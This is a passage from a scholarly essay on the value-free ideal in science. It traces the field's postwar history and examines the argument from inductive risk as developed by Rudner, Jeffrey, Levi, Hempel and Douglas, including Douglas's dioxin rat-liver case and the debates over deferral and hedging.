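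This explains the gap in Reisch's account, but Edgar admits that two texts are limited evidence. They show how some influential people described their subject, and don't show why others came to share the description. Katzav and Vaesen also dispute the idea that philosophy of science previously lacked professional standards. They list American philosophers who specialised in the field from about 1910, most of whom practised speculative philosophy, which used the results of the sciences to build a general picture of reality. Morris Cohen's *Reason and Nature* (1931), for instance, covers scientific laws and explanation along with ethics and politics. Cohen's student Ernest Nagel treated many of the same topics in much the same order in *The Structure of Science* (1961), which became a standard work, but he left out the speculation and most of the ethics and politics. So American philosophers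 already had a professional philosophy of science that included values before the value-free version became standard.

Fons Dewulf found no one who had excluded work on values from the philosophy of science. His *The Institutional Stabilization of Philosophy of Science* uses letters and minutes to trace the struggle over Malisoff's journal. When Malisoff died in November 1947, Carnap, Reichenbach, Frank and the philosopher Charles Morris tried to take it over, but supporters of the pragmatist West Churchman outnumbered them at a meeting in Chicago. Churchman did not want the field to become "respectable" in the eyes of experts, and the logical empiricists stayed away from his journal for a decade. In 1956 Nagel complained to the board about its quality. A reform followed, and in 1959 Richard Rudner became editor, with a new editorial team composed entirely of professional philosophers.

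Nobody in these documents asks for papers on science and society to be kept out. Curt Ducasse, who led the search for the new editor, wanted articles on the sociology of science as long as they were competent. Reichenbach, whose separation of discovery from justification is often blamed for the field's withdrawal from social questions, advised the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1952 that a programme should include the relations between science and society. Dewulf concludes that the withdrawal did not require anyone to exclude such work. When the discipline settled into philosophy departments around 1959, it had famous work to imitate on explanation and confirmation, such as Carl Hempel's, but none on science and society. Neurath was dead, Frank was old and had few graduate students, and Churchman left for management studies.

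The lack of models also needs explaining, however, and on this point Dewulf's account fits with Reisch's better than Dewulf suggests. An institute with secure funding might have given Frank the students he lacked. If hostility to the movement helped deprive him of one, the Cold War contributed to the shortage Dewulf describes, even if nobody on the journal's board was thinking about communism in 1959.

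Katzav and Vaesen think that exclusion did occur, much of it through grants. The NSF began to fund the history and philosophy of science through a dedicated programme in the late 1950s. In an earlier article, *The National Science Foundation and philosophy of science's withdrawal from social concerns* (2019), they argue that the logical empiricists who advised the programme favoured their own kind of work. The programme funded almost no research on values in science. Leading journals had also stopped publishing non-analytic philosophy, *The Philosophical Review* in about 1948 and *The Journal of Philosophy* in about 1958.

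The disagreement between Dewulf and Katzav and Vaesen is partly about how many people there were to exclude. Dewulf recognised only four of the philosophers on Katzav and Vaesen's 2019 list as philosophers of science. They replied with sixteen books from 1953 to 1967, all touching on values and all by people who worked mainly on the philosophy of science. The books show that the subject had not died out, but nobody knows how many of these people, who might have benefited from a grant, applied for one. The foundation did not publish records of the panel's meetings, and most of the advisers did not keep their reports. In a surviving worksheet from March 1959, Nagel turned down Feigl's proposal on the concepts of physics and another on human evolution, but did not reject Abraham Edel's on the social sciences. That does not look like hostility to values, though one worksheet is weak evidence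 either way. Katzav and Vaesen have stronger evidence in the advisers' publications, in which Nagel and others identified philosophy of science with logical analysis. Their reading of Reichenbach's letter, that he may have expected social scientists to do the social part, is also possible.

The grants came too late to have started the withdrawal, which was under way by the early 1950s, though they may well have made it permanent. The journals and departments mattered earlier, but analytic philosophers did not simply push others out; they also faced discrimination in hiring. *The Analytic Turn in American Philosophy* (2025) describes a generational conflict in which senior professors preferred to hire humanistic philosophers, while many students and recent graduates saw philosophy as a scientific discipline. This discrimination helped to unite logical empiricists with scientifically minded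 pragmatists and philosophers of ordinary language, who began to call themselves "analytic" after the war. Their later success therefore came partly from younger philosophers who already liked their work.

### Merton's norms and the apolitical scientist

Outside philosophy, the American sociologist Robert Merton had described how scientists keep personal and political interests out of their judgments. In a 1942 essay, later reprinted as *The Normative Structure of Science*, he named four norms that scientists expect one another to follow. Universalism means that they judge a claim by impersonal standards, whatever the claimant's race, nationality or class. Merton remarked that no Nazi decree could invalidate the Haber process, a method of making ammonia named after a chemist of Jewish descent. "Communism", which later writers often call "communalism", means that findings belong to everyone.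 Disinterestedness means that scientists do not falsify results for personal gain, and it can hold even if they are selfish, because rivals check their work. Organised scepticism means that they suspend judgment until the evidence is in, even about matters that a church or state holds sacred.

Merton's norms differ from the value-free ideal in that he called them moral as well as technical rules. On his account, science therefore depends on values that a community teaches and enforces. Universalism comes closest to the ideal, but it forbids only some of what the ideal forbids. A toxicologist violates universalism if she rejects a result because a foreigner obtained it. But if she demands stronger evidence before calling a solvent safe, because workers may die if she is wrong, she does not obviously violate any of Merton's four norms. Merton published in *Philosophy of Science*, but his students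 did not become philosophers, and Dewulf counts him among the models that the new discipline could have used but did not.

In 1942 Merton's contrast was with Nazi Germany. After the war the Soviet Union took its place, and Lysenko's victory over the geneticists in 1948 gave Americans an example of what happens when a government decides what is true. The historian Audra Wolfe has studied how the United States used this contrast abroad. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Science, Freedom, and the Cold War*, a summary of her argument, American propaganda from the late 1940s to the late 1960s promoted a picture of scientists as free from outside control. Scientists who worked with these campaigns, some without knowing it, tended to define the values of science as the opposite of communist science, and so as apolitical. The claim that science had no politics was useful to American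 foreign policy, which does not make it false but helps to explain why few Americans wanted to question it. The campaigns were mainly about autonomy, in Lacey's sense of scientists running their own affairs, and a scientist who has it can still let her politics affect her conclusions.

### The position around 1960

By the early 1960s political topics had largely disappeared from the journal *Philosophy of Science*, and there was near-consensus on the ideal. Douglas and Branch (2024), in *The social contract for science and the value-free ideal*, describe the version that prevailed as "only epistemic values in the practice of scientific inference". This is narrower than Weber's demand, which was mainly about professors presenting value judgments as findings. It does not cover lectures, and it applies to a step Weber hardly discussed, the scientist's decision that the evidence is good enough.

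There were exceptions. The journal devoted an issue to science and society in 1962, and Hempel wrote in the same decade that the social consequences of accepting a theory should count in deciding whether to accept it. Even Rudner, who was editor when the journal became a professional one, had argued there in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work.

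## How much evidence is enough: Rudner's argument and the first replies

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can do science without making ethical value judgments. His claim was about scientists acting as scientists ("qua" means "as"). Defenders of value-free science readily grant that scientists choose their problems and cannot shed their prejudices, so Rudner thought an argument based on those points was too weak. He wanted to find a value judgment inside the scientific method, one that even a perfectly disciplined scientist would have to make.

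His argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong the evidence has to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Therefore scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner took two examples from industrial quality control. People would demand strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill. They would accept weaker evidence that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. He thought that throughout science, the evidence required depends on how serious a mistake would be. He said it would be interesting to know how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for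 the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they had not demanded a higher one, and whether anyone had consciously put the question in this form. He left it to psychologists and sociologists to find out how often scientists do. He claimed that any adequate account of scientific method has to include the decision about how much evidence is enough, whether or not scientists notice making it.

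The idea came from statistics. Rudner credited Churchman, Russell Ackoff and the statistician Abraham Wald, who treated a statistical test as a choice between options with different losses. Churchman's *Theory of Experimental Inference* (1948) had already argued that scientists need value judgments to decide how much evidence to demand, though they must not accept a hypothesis merely because it suits their values. According to Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Churchman confined his remarks to ordinary statistical inference. Rudner extended them to every hypothesis in science.

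### Deriving the threshold

Rudner gave no formula for how much evidence is enough, but decision theory supplies one. Let p be the probability of a hypothesis H on the available evidence. Suppose that a firm must either accept H or reject it, and that a correct decision costs nothing. Wrongly accepting H costs A, and wrongly rejecting it costs B. If the firm accepts H, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)A. If it rejects H, it is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is pB. Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice when

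(1 − p)A < pB, which is the same as p > A/(A + B).

The underlying rule, which Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion, is to choose the option with the best expected result. The threshold for accepting a hypothesis then depends only on the ratio of A to B. If selling a lethal drug would be 99 times as bad as destroying a harmless batch, the manufacturer should accept that the drug is safe only when p exceeds 0.99. If shipping bad buckles and scrapping good ones would be equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A dairy might consider the hypothesis that a batch of milk is contaminated. Wrongly accepting it wastes the milk, while wrongly rejecting it makes children ill, which the dairy considers nine times as bad. The threshold is then 0.1, so at a probability of 0.2 the dairy should pour the milk away even though it is probably fine. "Accepting" the hypothesis here can only mean acting as if it were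 true, because nobody at the dairy need believe it.

The rule also determines how strong new evidence has to be. In terms of odds, the firm should accept H when p/(1 − p) is greater than A/B. If H starts at even odds and the cost ratio A/B is 99, the firm needs data more than 99 times as probable if H is true as if H is false.

Scientists seldom calculate p, however. Many use significance tests instead, and Rudner argued that choosing the significance level involves a value judgment. Suppose that toxicologists are testing whether a solvent causes tumours in rats. They reject the "null hypothesis" that it does not if the data would be improbable enough were that hypothesis true. The significance level is the probability that they will reject the null hypothesis if it is true. The power of the test is the probability that they will reject it if the solvent does cause tumours at some specified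 rate. With a fixed number of rats, a stricter significance level means less power, so the team can reduce the risk of a false alarm only by increasing the risk of missing a carcinogen.

Neither figure is the probability that the team's conclusion is right. Rudner blurred this in a footnote, where he wrote that somebody who uses the 5% level will be wrong one time in twenty over the long run. If toxicologists test 1,000 solvents, of which 100 cause cancer, at the 5% level and with 80% power, they will condemn 80 of the carcinogens and 45 of the 900 harmless solvents. The probability that a condemned solvent causes cancer is therefore 80 out of 125, or 0.64. By the formula, a ministry should act on such a result if wrongly condemning a solvent is less than about 1.8 times as bad as wrongly clearing one. Rudner's argument still holds despite this mistake, because the choice of level still shifts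 the balance between the two errors. But the threshold also depends on the test's power and on how common carcinogens are among the solvents tested.

### Jeffrey: probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey agreed that the consequences of error determine how much evidence is enough. He concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all, because those consequences depend on what other people will do with the hypothesis. Suppose that tests on a sample give a probability of 0.95 that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A vet who wants to protect a pet monkey might need a probability of 0.9, and a doctor who wants to protect a child might need 0.999. Accepting the hypothesis exposes the child to too much risk, and rejecting it denies the monkey a vaccine worth having. Applying the strictest standard to everyone does not help, since it is too strict for every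 less demanding use.

Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability and let the vet and the doctor each decide, an early form of deferral. He allowed that the scientist might instead make a separate decision for each use. But people will apply a law of nature in so many situations that it makes no sense to speak of *the* harm of wrongly accepting it.

Jeffrey's reply is strong wherever scientists can calculate a probability that their colleagues would accept. But he acknowledged that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, which he did not think was available, and that it does not resemble ordinary science. Electrodynamics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no probability to them. Many statisticians of his day also thought that in many cases nobody could justify any probability for a hypothesis.

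Wald had proposed doing without such probabilities by using the "minimax" rule, under which the experimenter picks the procedure whose worst possible result is least bad. Jeffrey thought this far too pessimistic as a general policy, because it amounts to treating nature as a malevolent opponent who knows the experimenter's preferences. The rule also still depends on values, since the experimenter has to say how bad each error would be, and the best procedure may therefore differ between the monkey and the child.

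### Levi: belief under the profession's rules

The philosopher Isaac Levi replied to Rudner in 1960. He agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, and thought that denying it was no better than accepting Rudner's conclusion. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) describes two arguments in his reply. The first is that people can accept a hypothesis without a practical aim, so accepting it is not the same as deciding to act on it. The second is that scientists who need a minimum probability for acceptance do not have to derive it from their own values. They commit themselves to their profession's rules of inference, and given that commitment they "need make no further value judgments".

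Levi's distinction between accepting and acting is sound. The dairy acts on the hypothesis of contamination without believing it. Audi gives the opposite case, a scientist who accepts that a drug is non-toxic and hopes to see it widely used, but refuses to support its general use until she has tested it further. She might still take it herself in an emergency. Audi concludes that "Is this hypothesis scientifically acceptable?" and "Is it reasonable to act on it?" are separate questions, and that Rudner gave no reason to think that the answer to the first must depend on ethics. The threshold formula raises the same difficulty, because the losses in it result from actions. It applies to belief only if somebody can specify how bad a false belief is in itself.

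Levi's claim about the rules is less secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 5% significance level as an example of such a rule. A toxicologist who applies it need not think about factory workers. But the profession has then chosen a balance between false alarms and missed carcinogens for her, and may not have chosen carefully. A statistics textbook that Rudner quotes says that the usual levels became established "without any rigid theoretical justification". Audi also notes that in 1960 Levi left open whether the rules set the same minimum for every scientist. If they allow differences, the individual still has to choose.

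Levi's defenders can answer that a profession may choose its rules for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics. Before particle physicists announced the Higgs boson in 2012, they required a signal so strong that background processes alone would have only about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of producing one at least as strong. No lives depended on the result, but the physicists were searching at many possible masses, which made a chance signal somewhere more likely, and a false discovery would have misdirected later research. So the fact that a standard of evidence is demanding does not show that ethical considerations produced it.

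Toxicology is a harder case for Levi, because a strict standard that keeps false findings out of the journals also causes more carcinogens to be missed. In 1962 he proposed that a scientist whose result is not significant should suspend judgment instead of accepting the null hypothesis. That is good advice for a journal article, but a ministry with a deadline for licensing the solvent may treat suspended judgment as clearance. A toxicologist who knows this can no longer say that her rule does not affect the workers. Agreed rules may still be worth keeping, if only because they make it harder for a researcher to bend the standard in secret.

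### Hempel: confirmation and acceptance

Hempel (1960) distinguishes rules of confirmation from rules of acceptance in *Science and Human Values*, an essay he reprinted with changes in 1965. The first specify which evidence supports a hypothesis and perhaps how strongly. The second specify how strong the support must be before scientists admit the hypothesis into the body of scientific knowledge. Hempel argues that values have no place in confirmation. A scientist who listed "it is good to ascertain the truth" among her evidence for a belt of radiation around the earth would add nothing to her case.

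Rules for accepting hypotheses do need values, because of what Hempel called inductive risk. A scientist may accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. Hempel argued that the problem of finding an adequate rule has no clear meaning until somebody has said how good or bad each of these outcomes is. In a factory, the values might be sums of money. In pure research, where no practical application is in view, he thought they reflect the aim of building an increasingly reliable, extensive and theoretically systematic body of information about the world. If people wanted an emotionally reassuring world view instead, they would have no reason to insist on agreement with the evidence.

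Hempel therefore agrees with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis presupposes values, but for pure research he names only values that defenders of the value-free ideal already allow. This is the most useful of the early replies, because it explains why Rudner's argument seems convincing for drugs and strained for astronomy. It doesn't resolve how to treat the large amount of research in between. The toxicologists' study of the solvent adds to general knowledge of how tumours form, and a ministry is also waiting for it. The same data might be good enough for a textbook but not for a licence. Hempel's rules could allow both verdicts only by setting different standards for the two uses, and Jeffrey would then ask why scientists should issue a single verdict at all.

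### The regress of probabilities

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. A scientist who determines that the degree of confirmation is p, he wrote, is simply accepting the hypothesis that the degree of confirmation is p. So if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, reporting a probability does too.

Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. He had described a man who will give odds of up to four to one that the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating. These odds show a degree of belief of 0.8, and the man does not need to accept any further statement about how confident he is. That seems right for a private bettor, but a toxicologist who publishes a probability of 0.95 is also claiming that the evidence supports this figure, and that claim may be wrong.

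Daniel Steel calls this problem "second-order uncertainty", as Brown explains in *For Values in Science*. The scientist can attach a probability to her claim about the probability, but that second probability is also uncertain, and so on without end. Brown grants that these uncertainties may matter less in practice at each step.

For a single decision, the regress does less harm than this suggests. Suppose the toxicologist has two models of how the solvent works and considers them equally likely to be right. One puts the probability that the solvent is safe at 0.90 and the other at 0.98, so her overall probability is 0.94. Because the expected loss from clearing the solvent is (1 − p)A, averaging the losses under the two models gives the same result as using 0.94 from the start. Her doubt about the models is a reason to do more research, but a ministry that must decide today can use the single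 figure if it trusts how she weighted the models.

More seriously, Brown points out that scientists can choose among several models and methods of estimation, which lead to different probabilities. If the ministry's threshold is 0.95, it will ban the solvent under one of the toxicologist's models and license it under the other. She can report both, but not every model that somebody might defend. Steel has also argued that using Bayesian methods to analyse confirmation does not remove inductive risk.

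The toxicologist therefore has to make choices that could affect workers, but it does not follow that she must consider those effects when she chooses, since she could simply pick the model with the better record of prediction. To show that she must, critics need the moral premise that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. Rudner's argument does not include this premise. Heather Douglas later made it central and applied it to decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion.

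### Is confirmation itself value-laden?

Hempel's division assumes that the support evidence gives to a hypothesis is value-free, and even Douglas agreed. A more radical argument from 2026 is that this support is not value-free. According to this argument, the best hope for a value-free account of confirmation is the mathematics of probability, and such an account works only if both the probabilities and the formula for measuring confirmation are free of non-epistemic values.

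The objection to the probabilities is that they depend on the choice of reference class. A fifty-year-old smoker who works with the solvent belongs to the class of smokers, the class of solvent workers and the class of fifty-year-olds, and each has its own rate of cancer. To state the probability that he will develop cancer, a scientist has to decide which class to use. Scientists also have to choose a formula for measuring confirmation. Suppose that one experiment raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9, and another raises the probability of a different hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.1. If confirmation is the increase in probability, the first experiment confirms its hypothesis more strongly (0.4 against 0.09). If confirmation is the factor by which the probability grows, the second does (10 against 1.8). According to the argument, evidence, theory and epistemic values do not settle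 either choice, so non-epistemic values have to.

The dispute over formulas matters more for how scientists describe evidence than for decisions. Both formulas leave the final probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, and the threshold rule uses only these. The choice of reference class is more troubling because it can change the final probability. But scientists often have epistemic reasons for their choice, such as knowing which characteristics affect cancer and having enough data on people who share them. Where they lack such reasons, they can report the rate for each class. Defenders of the argument still have to show that a choice the evidence leaves open must be an ethical one.

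The same gap weakened an earlier attempt by Rudner. W. V. Quine replied to Carnap that if choosing a language for science is a practical decision, so is choosing every scientific hypothesis. Rudner inferred that Quine's view also implies that scientists make value judgments. Jeffrey noticed that choosing a particular measure of support is also a practical decision in Carnap's theory of confirmation. But choosing metric units is a practical decision too, and few people would call it an ethical judgment.

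### What remains of Rudner's conclusion

Rudner never suggested that wanting a hypothesis to be true makes it more probable, and his critics concede that people who act on uncertain evidence have to weigh the consequences of possible errors. The open question is whether scientists must weigh them *as scientists*, and Rudner did not establish this for research in general. An astronomer who estimates the age of a distant galaxy can foresee no harm to anyone from an error, and may simply hold a belief or report a probability.

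The case is stronger for scientists who give advice. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She relies on how advisers have to communicate their results, and on the difference between private and public decisions. Suppose that a ministry wants its toxicologists to use the phrase "very likely" only for probabilities above 0.9, and that one of them thinks the probability that the solvent causes cancer is between 0.87 and 0.93. The toxicologist can leave her own estimate vague, but her report has to use either "very likely" or a weaker phrase. Her evidence does not determine which to use, and the ministry may ban the solvent if she uses one phrase but not if she uses the other.

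## Value judgments before the verdict: Douglas's dioxin case and the dispute over hedging

Before toxicologists choose between "very likely" and a weaker phrase, they have already made many uncertain choices about how to run the experiment, read the tissue and interpret the numbers. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended Rudner's question of how much evidence is enough to those earlier choices. She argued that when an error in any of them could foreseeably harm other people, scientists ought to weigh that harm. If she is right, Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities and leave decisions to others would not keep value judgments out of science, because they have already helped to produce the probabilities.

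Her case concerned the most toxic of the dioxins, which paper mills released when they bleached pulp with chlorine. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the first long-term study of whether it causes cancer in rats. Attention centred on the livers of the female rats. Three groups of 50 females received daily doses of 1, 10 or 100 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight for two years, while 86 controls received none. Regulators relied heavily on this study when they set limits for dioxin in the environment.

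### The test and the rats

Douglas first examines the choice of significance level. Some rats develop liver tumours without any dioxin, so toxicologists have to decide how large a difference from the control group counts as an effect. A strict level makes them more likely to miss a real effect, in which case regulators will allow too much dioxin and people exposed to it will be harmed. A lax level makes a false alarm more likely, and industry then pays for unnecessary regulation.

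Some regulators treat the highest dose without a significant response as safe. Toxicologists usually space their doses a factor of ten apart, so if they miss a real effect at one dose, the supposedly safe dose will be at least ten times too high. Using more rats would make both missed effects and false alarms rarer, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million at the time. Most researchers simply use the significance level that is traditional in their field or set by their software. Douglas does not argue that these conventions have worked badly, though she cites Carl Cranor's estimate that missed hazards cost society more than false alarms.

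### One set of slides, three counts

Pathologists then had to look at slides of liver tissue and decide which rats had tumours. Different people did this three times. Kociba's team reported its own count in 1978. Robert Squire re-read the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1980. In 1990 seven pathologists read them again at the request of the paper industry, using a classification system from the mid-1980s. Nobody repeated the experiment, but the numbers of rats with liver tumours, benign or malignant, changed considerably:

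| Daily dose (ng per kg) | Kociba's team, 1978 | Squire, 1980 | Seven pathologists, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (controls) | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Kociba's team found malignant tumours in 14 rats, while the 1990 panel found them in four. The new classification was meant to make such judgments clearer, but the seven pathologists could not agree on how to apply it and decided by majority vote.

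In all three readings, tumours were significantly more common at the two higher doses than among the controls, but not at the lowest dose. So the conclusion that dioxin causes liver tumours in rats did not depend on who read the slides, but the size of the effect did. At 10 nanograms, the tumour rate exceeded the controls' by about 30 percentage points in the 1978 reading and about 16 in the 1990 reading.

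A pathologist who classes every borderline slide as tumour-free will report few false tumours but miss some real ones, so dioxin will look less dangerous and the people exposed to it will bear the risk. A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as a tumour is more likely to make the opposite error, and industry may pay for unnecessary regulation. Douglas reports in a later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, that the 1990 reading helped to weaken Maine's water-quality standards. The industry's panel had the lowest counts, which invites suspicion, but her argument does not depend on bad faith, because honest pathologists also have to decide how to class borderline slides.

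Hiding from pathologists which dose each rat received could only partly solve this problem. Douglas approves of such blinding because it stops people from seeing what they want to see. If blinded pathologists are equally cautious about every slide, and borderline slides are equally common in every group, their errors also largely cancel out in the comparison. But in this study the two higher doses had visibly poisoned some of the livers, so an experienced pathologist could recognise those slides, and most of the borderline cases were at those doses. Scientists therefore have to check whether blinding solves the problem in their own study.

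### A threshold or a straight line

The third choice is how to get from the experimental doses to the much smaller doses people receive. Toxicologists have traditionally assumed that every poison has a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. Research on radiation gave them reason to doubt this for cancer. A single particle can damage one cell, and one damaged cell can grow into a tumour, so a smaller dose makes cancer less likely without ruling it out. US regulators assume the same of chemicals that damage DNA. They draw a line from the observed effects down to zero and permit the dose at which the added lifetime risk of cancer is one in a million.

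Dioxin fits neither model neatly. It does not seem to damage DNA, but it helps cells that are already damaged to grow into tumours. Defenders of a threshold could point out that, in the 1990 reading, acute poisoning appeared in all 18 of the livers with tumours at the highest dose and in eight of the nine at the middle dose, but in none at the lowest dose or among the controls. Perhaps dioxin killed liver cells, and the tumours arose as the liver grew new cells to replace them. Such poisoning generally has a threshold, so the cancer would have one too.

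Their opponents could reply that dioxin also promotes tumours in other organs, and that 50 rats are too few to reveal a small effect. Suppose 10% of rats develop liver tumours without dioxin, and the lowest dose raises this to 11%. The expected number among 50 rats rises from 5 to 5.5, which nobody could distinguish from chance. If people reacted the same way, an increase of one percentage point among ten million people would mean 100,000 more cancers.

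If scientists wrongly assume a threshold, regulators will protect the public too little, and if they wrongly assume a straight line, industry will face needlessly strict limits. This choice seems to matter much more than the reading of the slides. A straight line from zero to the excess at 10 nanograms reaches a risk of one in a million at about 0.000034 nanograms with the 1978 count, and at about 0.000064 nanograms with the 1990 count. By this crude calculation, which ignores differences between rats and people, the later count allows nearly twice the dose. Countries that assumed a threshold, however, permitted about 100 times as much dioxin as countries that did not, such as the United States.

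### The argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Joyce Havstad set out Douglas's reasoning as a formal argument in 2022. The next year Brown and Stegenga repaired a gap in her version, which moved from the claim that scientists *may* consider the consequences of error to the claim that they *ought* to. Brown gives the repaired argument, which in slightly simpler words runs:

1. If scientists have no duty to consider the predictable consequences of their errors, then they are not responsible for what they do as scientists.
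2. If they are not responsible for what they do as scientists, then they lack moral responsibilities that everyone else has.
3. Scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else.
4. So they are responsible for what they do as scientists.
5. So they ought to consider the predictable consequences of their errors.
6. Where scientists ought to consider inductive risks, and weighing those risks means considering non-epistemic consequences, non-epistemic values legitimately play a part in the internal stages of science.
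7. In the dioxin studies, errors have clear non-epistemic consequences.
8. So the scientists in these studies should weigh their inductive risks, and must consider non-epistemic consequences to do so.
9. So non-epistemic values legitimately play a part in the internal stages of these studies.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premises 1 to 3 supply the moral step that Rudner left out. Douglas supports them with ordinary cases. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The law also punishes drivers who ignore what might happen if they make a mistake.

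A defender could reply to premise 3 that some jobs carry exemptions. A defence lawyer need not worry about what a guilty client will do after an acquittal, since the prosecutor and the judge look after the public's safety. Douglas thinks scientists could claim a similar exemption only if knowledge outweighed every other good or if somebody else weighed the consequences for them. People evidently do not believe that knowledge outweighs every other good, since they restrict experiments on human beings and cancel expensive projects such as the superconducting supercollider. As for having somebody else weigh the consequences, she thinks the drawbacks of such oversight would exceed its benefits.

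Defenders who favor the second option usually use it against premise 6, which Brown, following Havstad, regards as the only plausible target. They can agree that errors about dioxin harm people and that someone has to consider that harm, but deny that non-epistemic values therefore belong in the science.

Scientists could keep social values out by settling unclear cases with a coin toss, or by epistemic values alone. Havstad objects that scientists do not normally work like this, and that adopting such a rule to keep social values out is itself a choice made for a social reason. The second objection proves little, because a person can support the value-free ideal for political reasons without letting politics affect any finding. Similarly, a football referee tosses a coin because it is fair, but fairness does not decide which team kicks off. The better objection to the coin toss is that it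 treats a missed carcinogen and a needless regulation as equally bad when they may not be.

### Handing the choices over

Deferral, the proposal that scientists report evidence and let others decide, works surprisingly well for the liver slides. The pathologists could have put borderline livers in a separate category, or published how each of the seven had voted. Regulators could then have calculated the tumour rate with and without the borderline cases and decided whether to use the more cautious figure.

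Havstad and Brown argued in 2017 that scientists can defer some of the choices they make on the way to a conclusion, but that these choices are too many and too complex to defer them all. If a study involves ten choices with two defensible options each, there are 1,024 versions of the result. A computer can rerun a statistical analysis for every version, but nobody can repeat a two-year experiment with a different strain of rat for each one. In some cases scientists also do not know how large the error is. Douglas mentions studies that use death certificates to determine cause of death. The certificates are particularly unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, and because nobody knows the error rate well, researchers cannot account for it in a final probability.

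Havstad and Brown make a good case that scientists cannot defer every choice to regulators, but scientists do not need to defer the ones that make little difference. If a different stain would change the tumour rate by a tenth of a percentage point, scientists need not consult regulators about it. The dioxin toxicologists could have reported the two choices that mattered most, the reading of the slides and the shape of the dose-response curve, without overwhelming anyone.

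Deferral can also keep cautious adjustments from compounding, an advantage its defenders could make more of. If a pathologist, a statistician and a toxicologist each lean towards caution and each double the estimated risk, the regulator receives an estimate eight times too high and, not knowing this, adds her own safety margin. Unadjusted figures would serve her better. But pathologists who settle borderline slides by habit may also lean one way without knowing it, so telling them not to think about consequences would not be enough to give her such figures. They would have to report how they treated the borderline slides.

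The regulator could also tell the pathologists in advance how to classify borderline slides. An accountable official would then make the value judgment, which would satisfy a version of the ideal that bans only scientists' personal values. It would not satisfy the ideal as Douglas words it, because concern for public health would still affect how the pathologists count tumours.

### Hedging and the climate panel

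In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended the ideal by arguing that scientists can hedge. When they are unsure of a claim, they can weaken it until it is practically certain. They can give a range instead of a number, say that something is possible instead of probable, or admit that they do not know. If they assert only what is beyond reasonable doubt, they need not weigh the consequences of being wrong, any more than people do when they say that plants need light. This is also a reply to Rudner's regress, which stops once someone reaches a claim that nobody could seriously doubt.

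Betz's example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its reports express uncertainty on a fixed scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Stephen John replied in 2015 that the IPCC's example does not vindicate the ideal.

The 2007 Fourth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change illustrates the difficulty with hedging. It projected that the sea would rise by between 0.18 and 0.59 metres by the end of the century. The report said that these figures left out possible rapid changes in the flow of the ice sheets, because scientists understood them too poorly to estimate them. The hedge was honest, but a city building a sea wall needs to know how high the water might come, and an engineer who overlooked the qualification could have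 built too low.

Elliott argued in 2011 that scientists should not "pass the buck", because they can do harm by withholding a judgment that would help people decide. Mathias Frisch later applied this principle to hedging. According to Brown, Frisch pointed out that scientists can pass the buck by endorsing a heavily qualified version of a claim and staying silent about the claim itself.

Hedged claims are less likely to be false because they rule out less. "Some dose of dioxin causes liver tumours in female rats" is almost certain, since all three readings of the slides support it, but it does not help an official who has to decide how much dioxin a paper mill may release into a river. "Anything below 1 nanogram is harmless" would help her much more, but it might be false. Elliott concludes that deciding whether and how much to hedge is an important value judgment. Brown agrees, granting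 that hedging is sometimes best but denying that scientists can know this before looking at the particular case.

Defenders can reasonably reply that scientists already choose their questions partly for social reasons, and could choose how precise a claim to examine in the same way. The toxicologists might ask which statements about dioxin would be useful to the official, then assert only those that meet a fixed and very high standard of evidence. Values would affect which statements they examine, but not whether they accept them. The toxicologists could even publish several statements, from the vague and nearly certain to the precise and doubtful, each with its probability.

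The rule of asserting only what is certain works when some useful statement meets that standard. It fails when none does and the official cannot wait, which is common in regulation. The toxicologists must then either tell her which curve they find more plausible, and risk a harmful mistake, or say nothing and leave the choice to somebody who understands the evidence less well. Either course could foreseeably hurt people, but the rule favours silence without comparing the two.

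### Recent attempts to revive deferral

Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, combines Jeffrey's view that scientists should only assign probabilities with Levi's distinction between deciding what to believe and deciding how to act, both early replies to Rudner. He responds to the problem of the many earlier choices by arguing that the laws of probability combine the uncertainties at each stage into the total uncertainty of the result. If both the slides and the curve are doubtful, the final probability reflects both doubts.

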